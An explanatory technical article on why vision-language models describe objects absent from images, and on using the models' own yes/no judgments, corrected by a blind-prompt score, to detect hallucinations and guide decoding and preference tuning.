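# Debiased self-judgment scores for guiding decoding and preference tuning

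## Why a model describes things that are not in the image

A large vision-language model (LVLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text as input and answers in text. People use such models to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and describe surroundings to blind users. The answers often contain hallucinations, meaning content that the image or other evidence does not support. For example, a caption may describe a woman sitting on a bench when the photograph shows no bench. Some researchers try to reduce these errors by having the model grade its own sentences, but the grades are flawed too. Both problems come from the way the model produces text.

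### From an image to a sentence

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. To handle images, an LVLM adds a vision encoder, which typically cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Vo (2026) calls these lists visual tokens in *From Pixels to Prompts*. A connecting module converts them into a form the language model can process along with the text prompt. LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in many hallucination experiments, turns a 336-by-336-pixel image into 576 visual tokens, according to *Visual Funnel* (2025). InstructBLIP, another common test model, passes the image through only 32 learned query tokens.

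From the image and the text so far, the model computes a raw number, the logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a caption so far reads "A kitchen with a stove, a sink and a", and only three continuations are possible: "microwave" with a logit of 3, "window" with 2 and "kettle" with 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits, as Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*.

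A decoding rule then picks a token, the software appends it to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "microwave". Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "window" comes up about one time in four. Temperature divides the logits before softmax; at 0.5, the probability of "microwave" rises to 87%. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities reach a total such as 90%, which drops "kettle" here.

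Beam search keeps several partial texts at once, extends each by one token and retains the most probable results. This can find a more probable text that greedy decoding misses. For example, greedy decoding picks a first word with probability 0.6 over one with probability 0.4. But if the best continuation has probability 0.3 after the first word and 0.9 after the second, the resulting texts have probabilities of 0.18 and 0.36. Aboulalaâ writes that chat systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026 because the most probable text tends to be short, bland or repetitive. Captioning research still uses it as a baseline.

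All of these rules operate on probability, and a probable sentence can be false. Training on captioned images ties words to pictures, but a model can also reduce its training error by learning which words usually go together.

### The language prior

Suppose a photographed kitchen has a stove, a sink and a window, but no microwave. Captions of kitchens often mention microwaves, so the words "a stove, a sink and a" make "microwave" more likely to come next, whatever the picture contains. A model's language prior is the set of probabilities it gives to possible next words based on text alone. The prior usually helps, because it keeps sentences fluent and fits ordinary scenes. It causes errors when a scene is unusual and the evidence from the image is too weak to outweigh it.

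Captioning systems described objects that weren't in the image before today's LVLMs existed. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) compared these systems' mistakes with the predictions of a language model given only the preceding words. One system wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture without a fork. The language model ranked "fork" first for the last word, while a classifier given only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The tested systems that hallucinated more also tended to make mistakes that agreed with the language model.

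The same pattern appears in LVLMs. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) used MSCOCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs that developers had used to build much of the models' training data. Roughly half of the objects the models hallucinated in an image were among the ten most common in the collection. In pictures with a dining table, the ten objects that most often appear with dining tables made up 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects, depending on the model.

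Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, tried to find out whether the vision encoder or the language model causes hallucinations. In their simplest example, a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, LLaVA-1.5 produced the word "seven" with or without the image. They also found that, on yes/no questions about objects that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly, its vision encoder alone could tell whether the object was present with 83% accuracy. But the precision and recall they report imply that about 82% of these questions had the same correct answer, so a detector that always gave that answer would have scored almost as well.

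In their other, more telling experiment, they compared the probabilities LLaVA-1.5 produced from image and text with those its language model produced from text alone. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It averaged 0.28 for correct answers and 0.11 for answers containing hallucinations, so the image had changed the output less when the model hallucinated. This is a correlation, and poor vision could also be a separate cause. *Watch Closely* (2025) lists limited perception alongside the language prior, especially for objects that fill only a small part of the picture.

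Larger and newer models still have the problem. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) puts the overall hallucination rate of GPT-5.2 at 27.7% and that of Gemini-3-Pro at 32.2%. These totals include other faults, such as going along with a user's false claim; the rates for the existence of objects alone were 14.5% and 22.0%. The task gets harder with several images. The 29 models in *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) averaged 36.1% accuracy, and the best reached 64.4%.

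Testing models without images isolates the prior most cleanly. For *MIRAGE* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time.

### Why longer captions contain more errors

A longer caption has more room for mistakes, and the rate of mistakes per object also goes up. When Li and colleagues asked the model mPLUG-Owl for a brief description instead of a short caption, its captions nearly tripled in length. The share of captions with at least one hallucinated object rose from 25% to 77%, and the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated doubled from 15% to 30%.

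Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*, measured how the image's influence on LLaVA-1.5 changes over the course of a caption. At each step, they computed the next-token probabilities with and without the image and measured the divergence between the two. For object words, the divergence was high at the start and fell sharply after roughly the first fifth of the text. In a sample of 100 captions, the hallucination rate in the remaining four fifths was about ten times that in the first fifth. Each prediction depends on the words already generated, so a false "microwave" can make a false "toaster" more likely.

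However, length may only be a proxy for another cause. Models tend to name the obvious things first, and Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* that hallucinations start when a model runs out of recognisable content but still has to continue the response. To test this, they cropped each image to about a third of its area in one experiment, which left fewer objects to name. In another, they put two sentences of description into the prompt and asked for further details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier in the response, which length alone would not explain.

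Zheng and colleagues also gave the models five different prompts for each image. Only about 30% of the hallucinated mentions were of objects that appeared in a single response, so writing several captions and keeping what they agree on would leave many of the false objects in place. Removing those objects requires checking the text against the image.

### Supervision from outside and from the model itself

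Most methods for making a model's outputs faithful and safe rely on an outside check. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) survey the usual sources in *Improving Alignment in LVLMs with Debiased Self-Judgment*. Some methods train on human corrections or ratings, and others on a stronger model's judgments. The correction tools LURE and Woodpecker use a second language model to rewrite the finished caption, and Woodpecker also uses separate vision models. The training method CSR relies on CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image.

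Such help requires money or computing time, and it can introduce errors. Li and colleagues suspect that some LVLMs learned to hallucinate from training examples written by text-only language models, because those examples described things the images did not contain. A signal from the LVLM itself would need no annotators and no second model. Yang and colleagues also argue, more speculatively, that outside supervision may be of limited use if future systems surpass both people and other models. Whether or not that happens, the signal is useful in practice only if a model that has just written "microwave" has some usable information that the microwave is not there. Testing this requires a way to count errors.

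### How researchers measure hallucination

The most common measure for captions is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced. It has two versions:

CHAIR_S = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

CHAIR_I = hallucinated objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

Suppose a model writes four captions that mention 12 objects in total. The first caption includes a microwave that is not in the picture, the third includes a fork and a cup that are not there, and the other two are correct. CHAIR_S, the share of captions with at least one such error, is 2/4, or 50%. CHAIR_I, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture, is 3/12, or 25%. Lower is better for both. A program finds the objects by matching the caption's words, including synonyms, against 80 MSCOCO categories. It counts an object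 as real if either the image labels or the human-written captions include it. The program does not detect wrong colours or positions, and scores are comparable only between captions of similar length.

CHAIR_S and CHAIR_I can move in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues found that replacing greedy decoding with beam search lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S from 22.4 to 19.6 but raised its CHAIR_I from 5.8 to 6.3. On InstructBLIP, beam search made both scores worse. Rohrbach and colleagues had found that beam search generally reduced hallucination in the captioning systems of 2018. Taken together, these results show that searching for more probable text does not reliably produce more faithful text.

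*FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) covers more kinds of error. A language model picks out the parts of an answer that describe the image and splits them into atomic facts, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own. A second model checks each fact against the image, and the score is the share it finds to be true. "A red cup stands to the left of the sink" contains four facts: there is a cup, there is a sink, the cup is red, and it stands to the left of the sink. If the cup is blue, the score is 0.75. A sentence-level version gives the share of descriptive sub-sentences without any hallucination, so this sentence would count as a failure.

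POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), by Li and colleagues, uses yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" instead of captions. Half of the questions are about objects that are present. The absent objects come in three levels of difficulty: random objects, objects that are common across the whole collection, and objects that often appear with what the image shows. The last group directly targets the language prior. An early version of LLaVA answered "yes" to 95% of the questions in the random set and got 54% right, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

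AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 amounts to guessing and 1 is perfect. Liu and colleagues used it to measure how well LLaVA-1.5 could separate real objects from hallucinated ones. The probability the model gave each object word while writing the caption had an AUROC of 0.69. They then prompted the same model, with no preceding caption, to name any one element of the image in a single word or phrase. The probability of each object as the answer had an AUROC of 0.85. Better information about the image was available in the model than its captions reflected, and removing the preceding text brought out more of it.

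Yang and colleagues introduced the debiased self-judgment score in 2025 as another attempt to draw out that information. It starts with how strongly the model answers "yes" when asked whether its own sentence is accurate, and corrects this using the score the model gives without the image. They use the result to choose sentences while the model writes, to detect unsafe answers, and to build data for training the model to prefer its better responses.

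## Getting a model to score its own output

A model that has written "There is a microwave on the counter" can take that sentence as input, along with a question such as "Is the description accurate?" The strength of its "yes" is the self-judgment score. The same method works for other yes/no questions, such as whether an answer is correct or unsafe.

The idea comes from work on text-only models. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested language models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, programming and other problems. They then showed each model a problem with one of its own answers and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability the model gave to "(A)" P(True). The largest model's answers were far more likely to be correct when P(True) was above 50% than they were overall.

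Getting a model to score its own image description requires deciding what to judge, how to word the question, what else to put in the prompt, and how to turn the answer into a number.

### Objects, sentences or whole answers

The narrowest question is about a single object, for example "Is there a microwave in this image?" It tests one claim, so a "yes" or "no" has a clear meaning. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) ask this kind of question the first time a caption mentions each object. This took about three questions per caption on MSCOCO photographs and four to seven on AMBER, a benchmark that covers several times as many kinds of object. However, software first has to find the object words in the caption, and the questions don't catch wrong colours or positions.

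Yang and colleagues mostly judge whole sentences, which requires no list of objects and also covers colours and positions. But one sentence can contain several claims, and they all share a single answer. "A red cup stands to the left of the sink" contains four. If only the colour is wrong, whether the sentence counts as accurate depends on how strict the reader is. A low score also doesn't show which claim is wrong.

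Judging a whole description makes this worse. If one of its 20 facts is false, FaithScore gives it 0.95, but a strict yes-or-no judge would answer "no". Yang and colleagues use whole-answer judgments to test whether the self-judgment score tracks accuracy and to filter training data. While a model is writing, judging each sentence is more practical, because software can replace a bad sentence before it affects the next one.

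### The wording of the question

To score a description, Yang and colleagues prompt the model to analyse the image and determine whether the description is accurate. They then give the description and the permitted answers, "yes", "no" or "maybe". For question answering, they add the question and ask whether the answer is correct. For safety, they ask whether the answer contains harmful and unethical suggestions, so a strong "yes" suggests that the answer is unsafe. The prompt for scoring descriptions for training data seems to contain a mistake, because it refers to whether "the answer to the question" is correct but includes no question.

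"Maybe" lets the model express doubt, but the paper's ablations, which each remove or change one part of the method, don't test whether this option improves the score. Kadavath and colleagues tested a somewhat similar option by replacing the last choice in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", and accuracy fell sharply. Their largest model picked the new option too rarely, even when given 20 worked examples. Calibration, meaning how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right, also got worse. This result is a reason to test "Maybe" but not enough to reject it, because the two options differ.

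The wording also determines which answer counts as good. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reverse the question. They ask the model whether a sentence mentions objects that are not in the image, and use the probability of "No" as the score. Some models, like the early version of LLaVA that Li and colleagues tested, say "yes" too readily. This bias raises every score under Yang and colleagues' wording and lowers every score under Chen and colleagues'. If it shifts all scores equally, the sentences stay in the same order, but a fixed cut-off will be in the wrong place.

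### What else goes into the prompt

The prompt normally includes the image. Leaving the image out gives the blind score, which Yang and colleagues use for their correction. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) also uses blind images to estimate confidence.

The prompt could also include the caption so far, since some sentences, such as "It is next to the window", make no sense alone. But Yang and colleagues' formula contains only the question, the image and the sentence. Wang and Lai tested both options for questions about objects. Adding the caption lowered the AUROC by 0.006 to 0.027, depending on the model and the images. It mostly made the models more likely to confirm their mistakes. Their rate of answering "yes" rose by 5.8 to 9.5 percentage points for hallucinated objects and changed by at most two points for real ones.

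Kadavath and colleagues generated five answers to a question, showed the model all five and asked whether a particular one was true. Seeing the other answers clearly improved the model's judgments of short answers, but helped less with long ones such as computer programs. The method could backfire with image descriptions, because models often repeat the same false object from one response to the next, as Zheng and colleagues found. If three of five captions mention a microwave that isn't in the image, the repetition may make it seem more credible.

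Worked examples in the prompt mainly improved the calibration of P(True) and did less for its AUROC. They should therefore matter more to someone who needs a meaningful cut-off than to someone who only wants to rank candidates.

Many newer models write out some reasoning before they answer, which can make the score less reliable. On Wang and Lai's object questions, Qwen3.5-9B had an AUROC of about 0.80 with reasoning on, which is the default, and between 0.93 and 0.95 with it off. This may be because, with reasoning on, the first token begins the reasoning instead of giving the answer.

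### Three ways to read the answer

The score comes from the logits for the token that follows the question. "Yes" and "yes" are different tokens with separate logits, so a score has to combine them somehow. Yang and colleagues add the two logits:

summed score = z(Yes) + z(yes)

A second option is the probability that the answer is "yes" in either spelling:

P(yes) = [exp z(Yes) + exp z(yes)] / Σ_j exp z_j

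The third is the log-odds, which compares "yes" with "no". With one spelling of each, it is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". With two, it becomes:

log-odds = log[exp z(Yes) + exp z(yes)] − log[exp z(No) + exp z(no)]

The table shows all three applied to invented logits, assuming every other token has negligible probability. The middle column is sentence A with 10 added to each logit.

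| | Sentence A | Sentence A, plus 10 | Sentence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Yes" | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Logit of "yes" | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Logit of "No" | 3 | 13 | 8 |
| Logit of "no" | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Logit of "maybe" | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Summed score | 6 | 26 | 10 |
| P(yes) | 67% | 67% | 12% |
| Log-odds | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies the top and the bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(c), which cancels:

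exp(z_i + c) / Σ_j exp(z_j + c) = exp(c) exp(z_i) / [exp(c) Σ_j exp(z_j)] = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

P(yes) therefore stays at 67%, and the log-odds stays at 1 because the constant drops out of the subtraction. The summed score, however, rises by 20. Training a model to predict text doesn't directly constrain this shared level, so it can differ between prompts and make the summed score misleading. Sentence B, for example, has a higher summed score than sentence A, but the model would probably answer "no" for it.

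Another weakness of the sum is that an unlikely spelling can lower it sharply. If the logit of "yes" in sentence A fell from 2 to −2, the summed score would drop from 6 to 2, but P(yes) would fall only from 67% to 64%, because the model could still answer "Yes" with a capital letter.

P(yes) falls when "maybe" becomes more likely, while the log-odds depends only on "yes" and "no". If "yes" and "no" are the only options, the two scores always rank sentences in the same order, since P(yes) is then 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)). Wang and Lai use this two-option version. In it, a log-odds of 1 gives a probability of 73%, compared with 67% in the table, because "maybe" no longer has any probability.

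The log-odds is safer to store than the probability. Standard single-precision arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1 once the log-odds passes about 17, so very confident answers can't be ranked against each other. In Wang and Lai's data from Qwen3-VL-8B, 55% of the stored object mentions from AMBER tied at 1. When they replayed the data with a cut-off meant to reject half of the mentions, it rejected 91%. With double precision, it rejected 49.5%.

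### Evidence that the score tracks accuracy

Yang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 randomly chosen MSCOCO images and then judge each description. For this test, they report using only the logit of "Yes" as the score. They compared these scores with FaithScore using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the descriptions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.673 for LLaVA-1.5, and the same analysis gave 0.629 for InstructBLIP and 0.750 for mPLUG-Owl2.

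These correlations are substantial, but they were measured across descriptions of different images. A clear photograph of a dog on a lawn may lead to both an accurate description and a confident "yes", while a cluttered street scene may lead to neither. A model's scores could therefore correlate well with FaithScore even if the model couldn't pick the best of five sentences about the same image. Other models also produce FaithScore, which contains errors of its own.

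Chen and colleagues tested the judgments more directly. They had LLaVA-1.5 caption 500 MSCOCO images and compared the captions with the labels to find hallucinated objects. They then asked the model about each of these objects separately, for example "Is there a clock in the image?", and deleted the object from the caption if the model answered "No". CHAIR_S fell from 49.0 to 36.0 and CHAIR_I from 14.3 to 9.3, without another model judging the objects. The change in CHAIR_I implies that the model answered "No" for about 39% of its hallucinated mentions.

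That experiment shows only the benefit, because Chen and colleagues did not ask about real objects. A model that answered "No" to everything would have achieved perfect scores. Wang and Lai asked about both kinds:

| Model | Images | Hallucinated objects denied | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MSCOCO | 62% | 0.90 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER | 58% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MSCOCO | 62% | 0.94 |
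| Qwen3-VL-8B | AMBER | 44% | 0.95 |

These and two other Qwen models answered "no" for only 1% to 9% of the real objects. Qwen3-VL-8B's captions of 1,000 MSCOCO images contained 651 hallucinated objects and 2,402 real ones. Deleting every object for which the model answered "no" would remove about 400 of the hallucinated objects. It would also remove between 24 and 216 of the real ones, if the 1% to 9% range applies to this model.

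LLaVA-1.5 denied a larger share of its hallucinations in Wang and Lai's experiment than in Chen and colleagues'. The two experiments used almost the same wording, but Wang and Lai counted only the first mention of each object in an image, which may explain part of the difference.

### Why checking works better than writing

Chen and colleagues call the difference between the two tasks a generative-discriminative gap. They argue that the language prior has less influence on an answer about a specific object than on an open-ended description of the image. Kadavath and colleagues saw a related pattern in text-only models, whose ability to judge answers improved relative to their ability to produce them as the models grew. This fits the common intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one.

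The separate question may instead help simply because it removes the caption, whose words can make a false "microwave" more likely. Chen and colleagues' experiment could not settle this, because they removed the caption and changed the task at the same time. When Wang and Lai put the caption back and asked the same question, only 14% to 24% of the hallucinations the models had denied turned into a "yes". The preceding words explain part of the gap, but most of the benefit seems to come from asking a direct question. Wang and Lai caution that they did not intervene in the writing itself, and that adding the caption also changed the format of the conversation.

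Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could classify smaller models' answers more easily than their own. A model's own mistakes tend to be answers it rates as plausible, so they may lie close to its threshold for accepting an answer. Without worked examples, P(True) was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated.

### Where the score fails

In Wang and Lai's results, the models answered "yes" to between 38% and 56% of their own hallucinations, even when given only the image and a direct question. Adjusting the cut-off catches some of these. On AMBER, Qwen3-VL-8B denied fewer than half of its hallucinations but had the highest AUROC, so it must have given many of the rest a less confident "yes" than it gave to real objects. But the scores of the hallucinations it affirmed still overlap with those of real objects, so no cut-off separates the two completely.

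A score threshold that suits one model can be useless for another. To reject the lowest-scoring 35% of object mentions, Wang and Lai needed a threshold of 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B (about 1.1 and 9.2 in log-odds). Applying the 0.75 threshold to Qwen3-VL-8B would accept many of its lowest-scoring mentions. Wang and Lai therefore set the threshold by rank, comparing each new score with those of earlier mentions from the same model.

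Further training can also push a model's probabilities toward 0 or 1. Kadavath and colleagues briefly examined models trained with reinforcement learning to be helpful and harmless, and found their probabilities much too extreme. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. Temperature does not change the order of scores based on log-odds, so a hallucinated object that scores above real ones will still do so after the adjustment.

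The score is also weaker late in a caption, where hallucinations are common and it is most needed. In all eight combinations of model and image collection that Wang and Lai studied, the AUROC was lower in the last fifth of the caption than in the first. A single threshold that rejected 35% of all mentions removed 5% to 18% of the real objects in the first fifth and 30% to 50% in the last. Objects that a model mentions late are often small or partly hidden, which may make them harder to confirm.

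### Information that the answer leaves out

Before a model computes its logits, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. In *TruthLens*, Wu, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden states contain better information about hallucinations than the output does. They had three LVLMs caption 5,000 MSCOCO images and collected the last layer's hidden states for real and hallucinated object words. They trained a linear classifier on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest. The classifier separated the two groups clearly, and much better than the probability the model had given each object word.

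This result does not show that a yes/no question would have missed the same information. Wu and colleagues measured the output by the probability of a word during captioning, which Liu and colleagues showed to be a weak signal. The classifier also had the advantage of learning from labelled examples.

Wang and Lai's data allow a fairer comparison. Their yes/no questions, which required no training, did about as well as a linear classifier trained with labels on the model's hidden states. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the questions reached an AUROC of 0.916 averaged over MSCOCO and AMBER, against 0.919 for the classifier. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the questions did slightly better, at 0.930 against 0.919.

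However, the two methods make different mistakes. Wang and Lai built a second classifier that learns from the hidden states without labels. It placed 68% to 82% of the hallucinations that the models had answered "yes" to in the most suspicious 35% of all mentions, but only 17% to 29% of the real objects that got a "yes". Combining this classifier with the questions raised the AUROC on MSCOCO from 0.896 to 0.919 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 0.941 to 0.952 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The gains are modest, but they come mostly from cases near the threshold, where the yes/no answer is least useful.

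Wu and colleagues instead trained the model to expose the hidden information. They fine-tuned it on 4,000 labelled images so that a special token, which the model almost never produces, became more probable at real objects than at hallucinated ones. They used this token's log-probability as the score. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this improved the AUROC for MSCOCO by over 17% compared with the best earlier method they tested. The method adds no computation when the model writes a caption, but it requires labelled data, and avoiding labelling is the main attraction of self-judgment.

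### Access to the numbers

Hidden states are available only to people who can run the model themselves. The same is true of raw logits. Yang and colleagues list this as a limitation and write that models such as GPT-4 do not provide token likelihoods. That is no longer true of all commercial models. Some interfaces return log-probabilities, or logprobs, for the chosen token and its most likely alternatives. A log-probability is the logit minus a term that is the same for every token, so this term cancels when "no" is subtracted from "yes":

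log P(yes) − log P(no) = z(yes) − z(no)

A developer can therefore compute the log-odds from logprobs, but not Yang and colleagues' summed score, because logprobs don't preserve the shared level of the logits. If only the 20 most likely tokens are returned and "no" is not among them, the developer knows only that the log-odds is above a certain value.

Support for logprobs varies by model, and most of the evidence comes from users' posts on the companies' developer forums. For OpenAI's models, a user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirmed that a request for 20 alternatives worked with GPT-4.1 nano. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread last active in March 2026, the same kind of request with reasoning switched off worked with GPT-5.4 but failed with GPT-5.4 mini. The user who started *GPT-5.1/5.2* also had to switch off reasoning, and got an empty list after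 turning on structured outputs, a setting that forces the answer into a fixed format. A yes/no judge built on these models therefore has to use plain-text output.

Google, by contrast, appears to have reduced its support for logprobs. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini models on Vertex AI in July 2025. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later found that previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun to reject requests that had worked before, and one wrote that logprobs had stopped working on 2.5 as well. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported receiving none from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. Because support can disappear suddenly, a developer should send a test request to the exact model before building on this score.

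Without logprobs, one workaround is to estimate an answer's probability by asking the same question many times at a temperature of 1 and counting the answers. The estimate is rough, because 50 "yes" answers out of 50 are consistent with a probability of either 0.99 or 0.9999, and Qwen3-VL-8B's threshold was in that range.

Another method is to have the model state its confidence as a number. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) gives reason to distrust such numbers, because it found that a model's stated confidence depended little on what the model had just written about the image. Qwen3-VL-8B described an image, reasoned about it, answered a question, and then rated its confidence in its vision and its reasoning from 0 to 10. The researchers varied parts of the text before the ratings and measured how much the distribution of ratings changed. In 64% to 73% of cases, the vision rating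 hardly changed, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.1 or less. Training meant to improve the model's calibration raised this share to between 70% and 79%.

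## Correcting the score for what the text alone suggests

A model may answer "yes" to "There is a microwave on the counter" because the image shows one, or because most kitchens have one. The self-judgment score mixes these two influences. To separate them, Yang and colleagues ask the model the same question without the image.

### The blind score

The second answer gives the blind score, Score′. Like the original Score, it is the sum of the logits of "Yes" and "yes", but the prompt contains only the question and the sentence.

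The blind score depends on how plausible the sentence sounds and how readily the model says "yes". The prompt still contains an instruction to analyse "the provided image", although there isn't one. *MIRAGE* found that many models answer anyway. But a model that has learned to notice missing images may lean towards "no" for every sentence, and its blind score then contains little information about plausibility.

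Models can strongly favour certain answers based on the text alone. In *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked models about the colour, shape and number of 80 kinds of object, with either no image or a meaningless one. The models' preferred answers included "white", "round" and "many".

To test whether such expectations affect self-judgment, Yang and colleagues rescored the image descriptions without the images. Spearman's correlation between the scores with and without images was 0.273 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.371 for InstructBLIP and 0.296 for mPLUG-Owl2. They conclude that the models' judgments are biased towards the text.

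The correlation alone doesn't prove that the judge relies on what the text alone suggests, because plausible sentences are also more often true. For example, a description of a kitchen is more likely to be right if it mentions a sink than if it mentions a giraffe. Even a judge that relied only on the image would therefore tend to give plausible sentences higher scores.

A better test would compare equally accurate descriptions and check whether the more plausible ones still score higher. A partial correlation does roughly this. LLaVA-1.5's sighted scores had a correlation of 0.673 with FaithScore. If its blind scores had a correlation of 0.273 / 0.673 = 0.41 with FaithScore, accuracy could explain the whole link between sighted and blind scores. If the correlation were lower, bias could explain part of the link. The corresponding thresholds for InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2 are 0.59 and 0.39.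 Yang and colleagues do not report how well the blind scores correlate with FaithScore.

The shared level of the logits, which the summed score includes, could also create a correlation by raising both scores for the same sentences.

### What the formula does

Yang and colleagues combine the two scores into the debiased self-judgment score:

S = (1 + α) × Score − α × Score′

The contrast strength, α, sets how much the blind score counts. At α = 0, the formula returns the original score. Yang and colleagues use α = 1 for choosing sentences and building training data, and 0.1 for detecting unsafe answers.

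To see the effect, call the blind score p, for prior, and call the change that the image makes e, for evidence. Then Score = p + e and Score′ = p, which gives:

S = (1 + α)(p + e) − αp = p + (1 + α)e

The formula keeps the prior at full weight and gives more weight to the evidence from the image, e. That evidence counts double at α = 1 and only 10% more at α = 0.1. Plain subtraction would remove the prior, because Score − Score′ = e. Very large values of α have nearly the same effect on the ranking.

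Suppose a kitchen has no microwave, but a cat is asleep in the sink. Sentence A is "There is a microwave on the counter", and sentence B is "A cat is asleep in the sink". With invented scores, the formula gives:

| | Sentence A (false) | Sentence B (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the image | 18 | 17.5 |
| Blind score | 17 | 14 |
| Change due to the image | 1 | 3.5 |
| S at α = 0.1 | 18.1 | 17.85 |
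| S at α = 0.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| S at α = 1 | 19 | 21 |

Sentence A is false, but it gets the higher original score because microwaves are common in kitchens. The image adds much more support for sentence B than for A, so their corrected scores are equal at α = 0.2 and B scores higher only above that value.

In this example, the image raises even the false sentence's score by 1. This could happen if a model is more likely to output "yes" when given any image. Shifting every score equally keeps the sentences in the same order but moves their scores relative to a fixed threshold. Changing α also moves the scores, so each value of α needs its own threshold.

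The calculation assumes that the text has the same influence with and without the image. A clear image may reduce that influence. Suppose only a fraction k of the prior carries over, so that Score = kp + e. The formula then gives:

S = [k − α(1 − k)]p + (1 + α)e

At α = 1, the weight of the prior is 2k − 1. This is negative when k is below 0.5, so the formula penalises sentences for being plausible. A true but ordinary sentence, such as "There is a sink under the window", could then score lower than a false but unusual one.

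The correlations of about 0.3 suggest this could happen in practice. If sighted and blind scores vary by similar amounts, a correlation of 0.3 gives a k of about 0.3 and a weight of −0.4 for the prior. Yang and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary, so the actual weight is unknown.

Summing the logits causes another problem here, because removing the image can change the shared level of the logits, and the subtraction doesn't cancel that change. Using the log-odds for both scores cancels it. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) writes the same formula in terms of log-odds to analyse answers to yes/no questions.

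### When the prior deserves its weight

With log-odds, the sum p + e has the same form as Bayes' rule:

log-odds after seeing the image = log-odds before + log of the likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the image would be if the sentence were true with how probable it would be if the sentence were false. A model that combined the two terms correctly would need no correction, and any α above zero would count the same evidence more than once. The formula helps if the model gives the image too little weight. If the image gets a fraction w of the correct weight, the ideal α is 1/w − 1, so α = 1 suits a model that gives the image half the correct weight.

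Prior knowledge matters most when the image is unclear. Suppose a photograph shows a small blurred object beside a keyboard. "There is a mouse beside the keyboard" has a prior log-odds of 3, and the image adds 0.5. "There is a lemon beside the keyboard" has a prior log-odds of −3, and the image adds 1. Under plain subtraction, the lemon sentence scores higher, at 1 to 0.5. Under the debiased score with α = 1, the mouse sentence scores higher, at 4 to −1, and the lemon sentence would overtake it only if α were above 11.

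Zhang and colleagues tested full removal on questions with a fixed set of answers. They divided each answer's probability by its probability without the image, which is equivalent to subtracting the log-probabilities. On MME, a benchmark that scores different abilities separately, this raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 313 to 335 on questions about objects and from 260 to 315 on attributes such as colour. Its reasoning score, which covers common sense, arithmetic, translation and code, fell from 318 to 303.

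The loss was larger for LLaVA-1.5-13B with a meaningless placeholder token in place of the image. Full removal lowered its reasoning score from 357 to 278, while partial subtraction with α = 1 raised it slightly, to 361. For the 7B model with no image at all, however, partial subtraction lowered the reasoning score to 280, well below the result of full removal.

Some questions can be answered with little help from the image. On parts of MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, Zhang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 did as well or better without the images. Partial subtraction lowered its average accuracy from 35.7% to 34.3%. Safety judgments can also depend little on the image, because instructions for building a weapon are harmful whatever the image shows. In such cases the text is evidence, so a small α makes more sense.

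### The formula's origin in visual contrastive decoding

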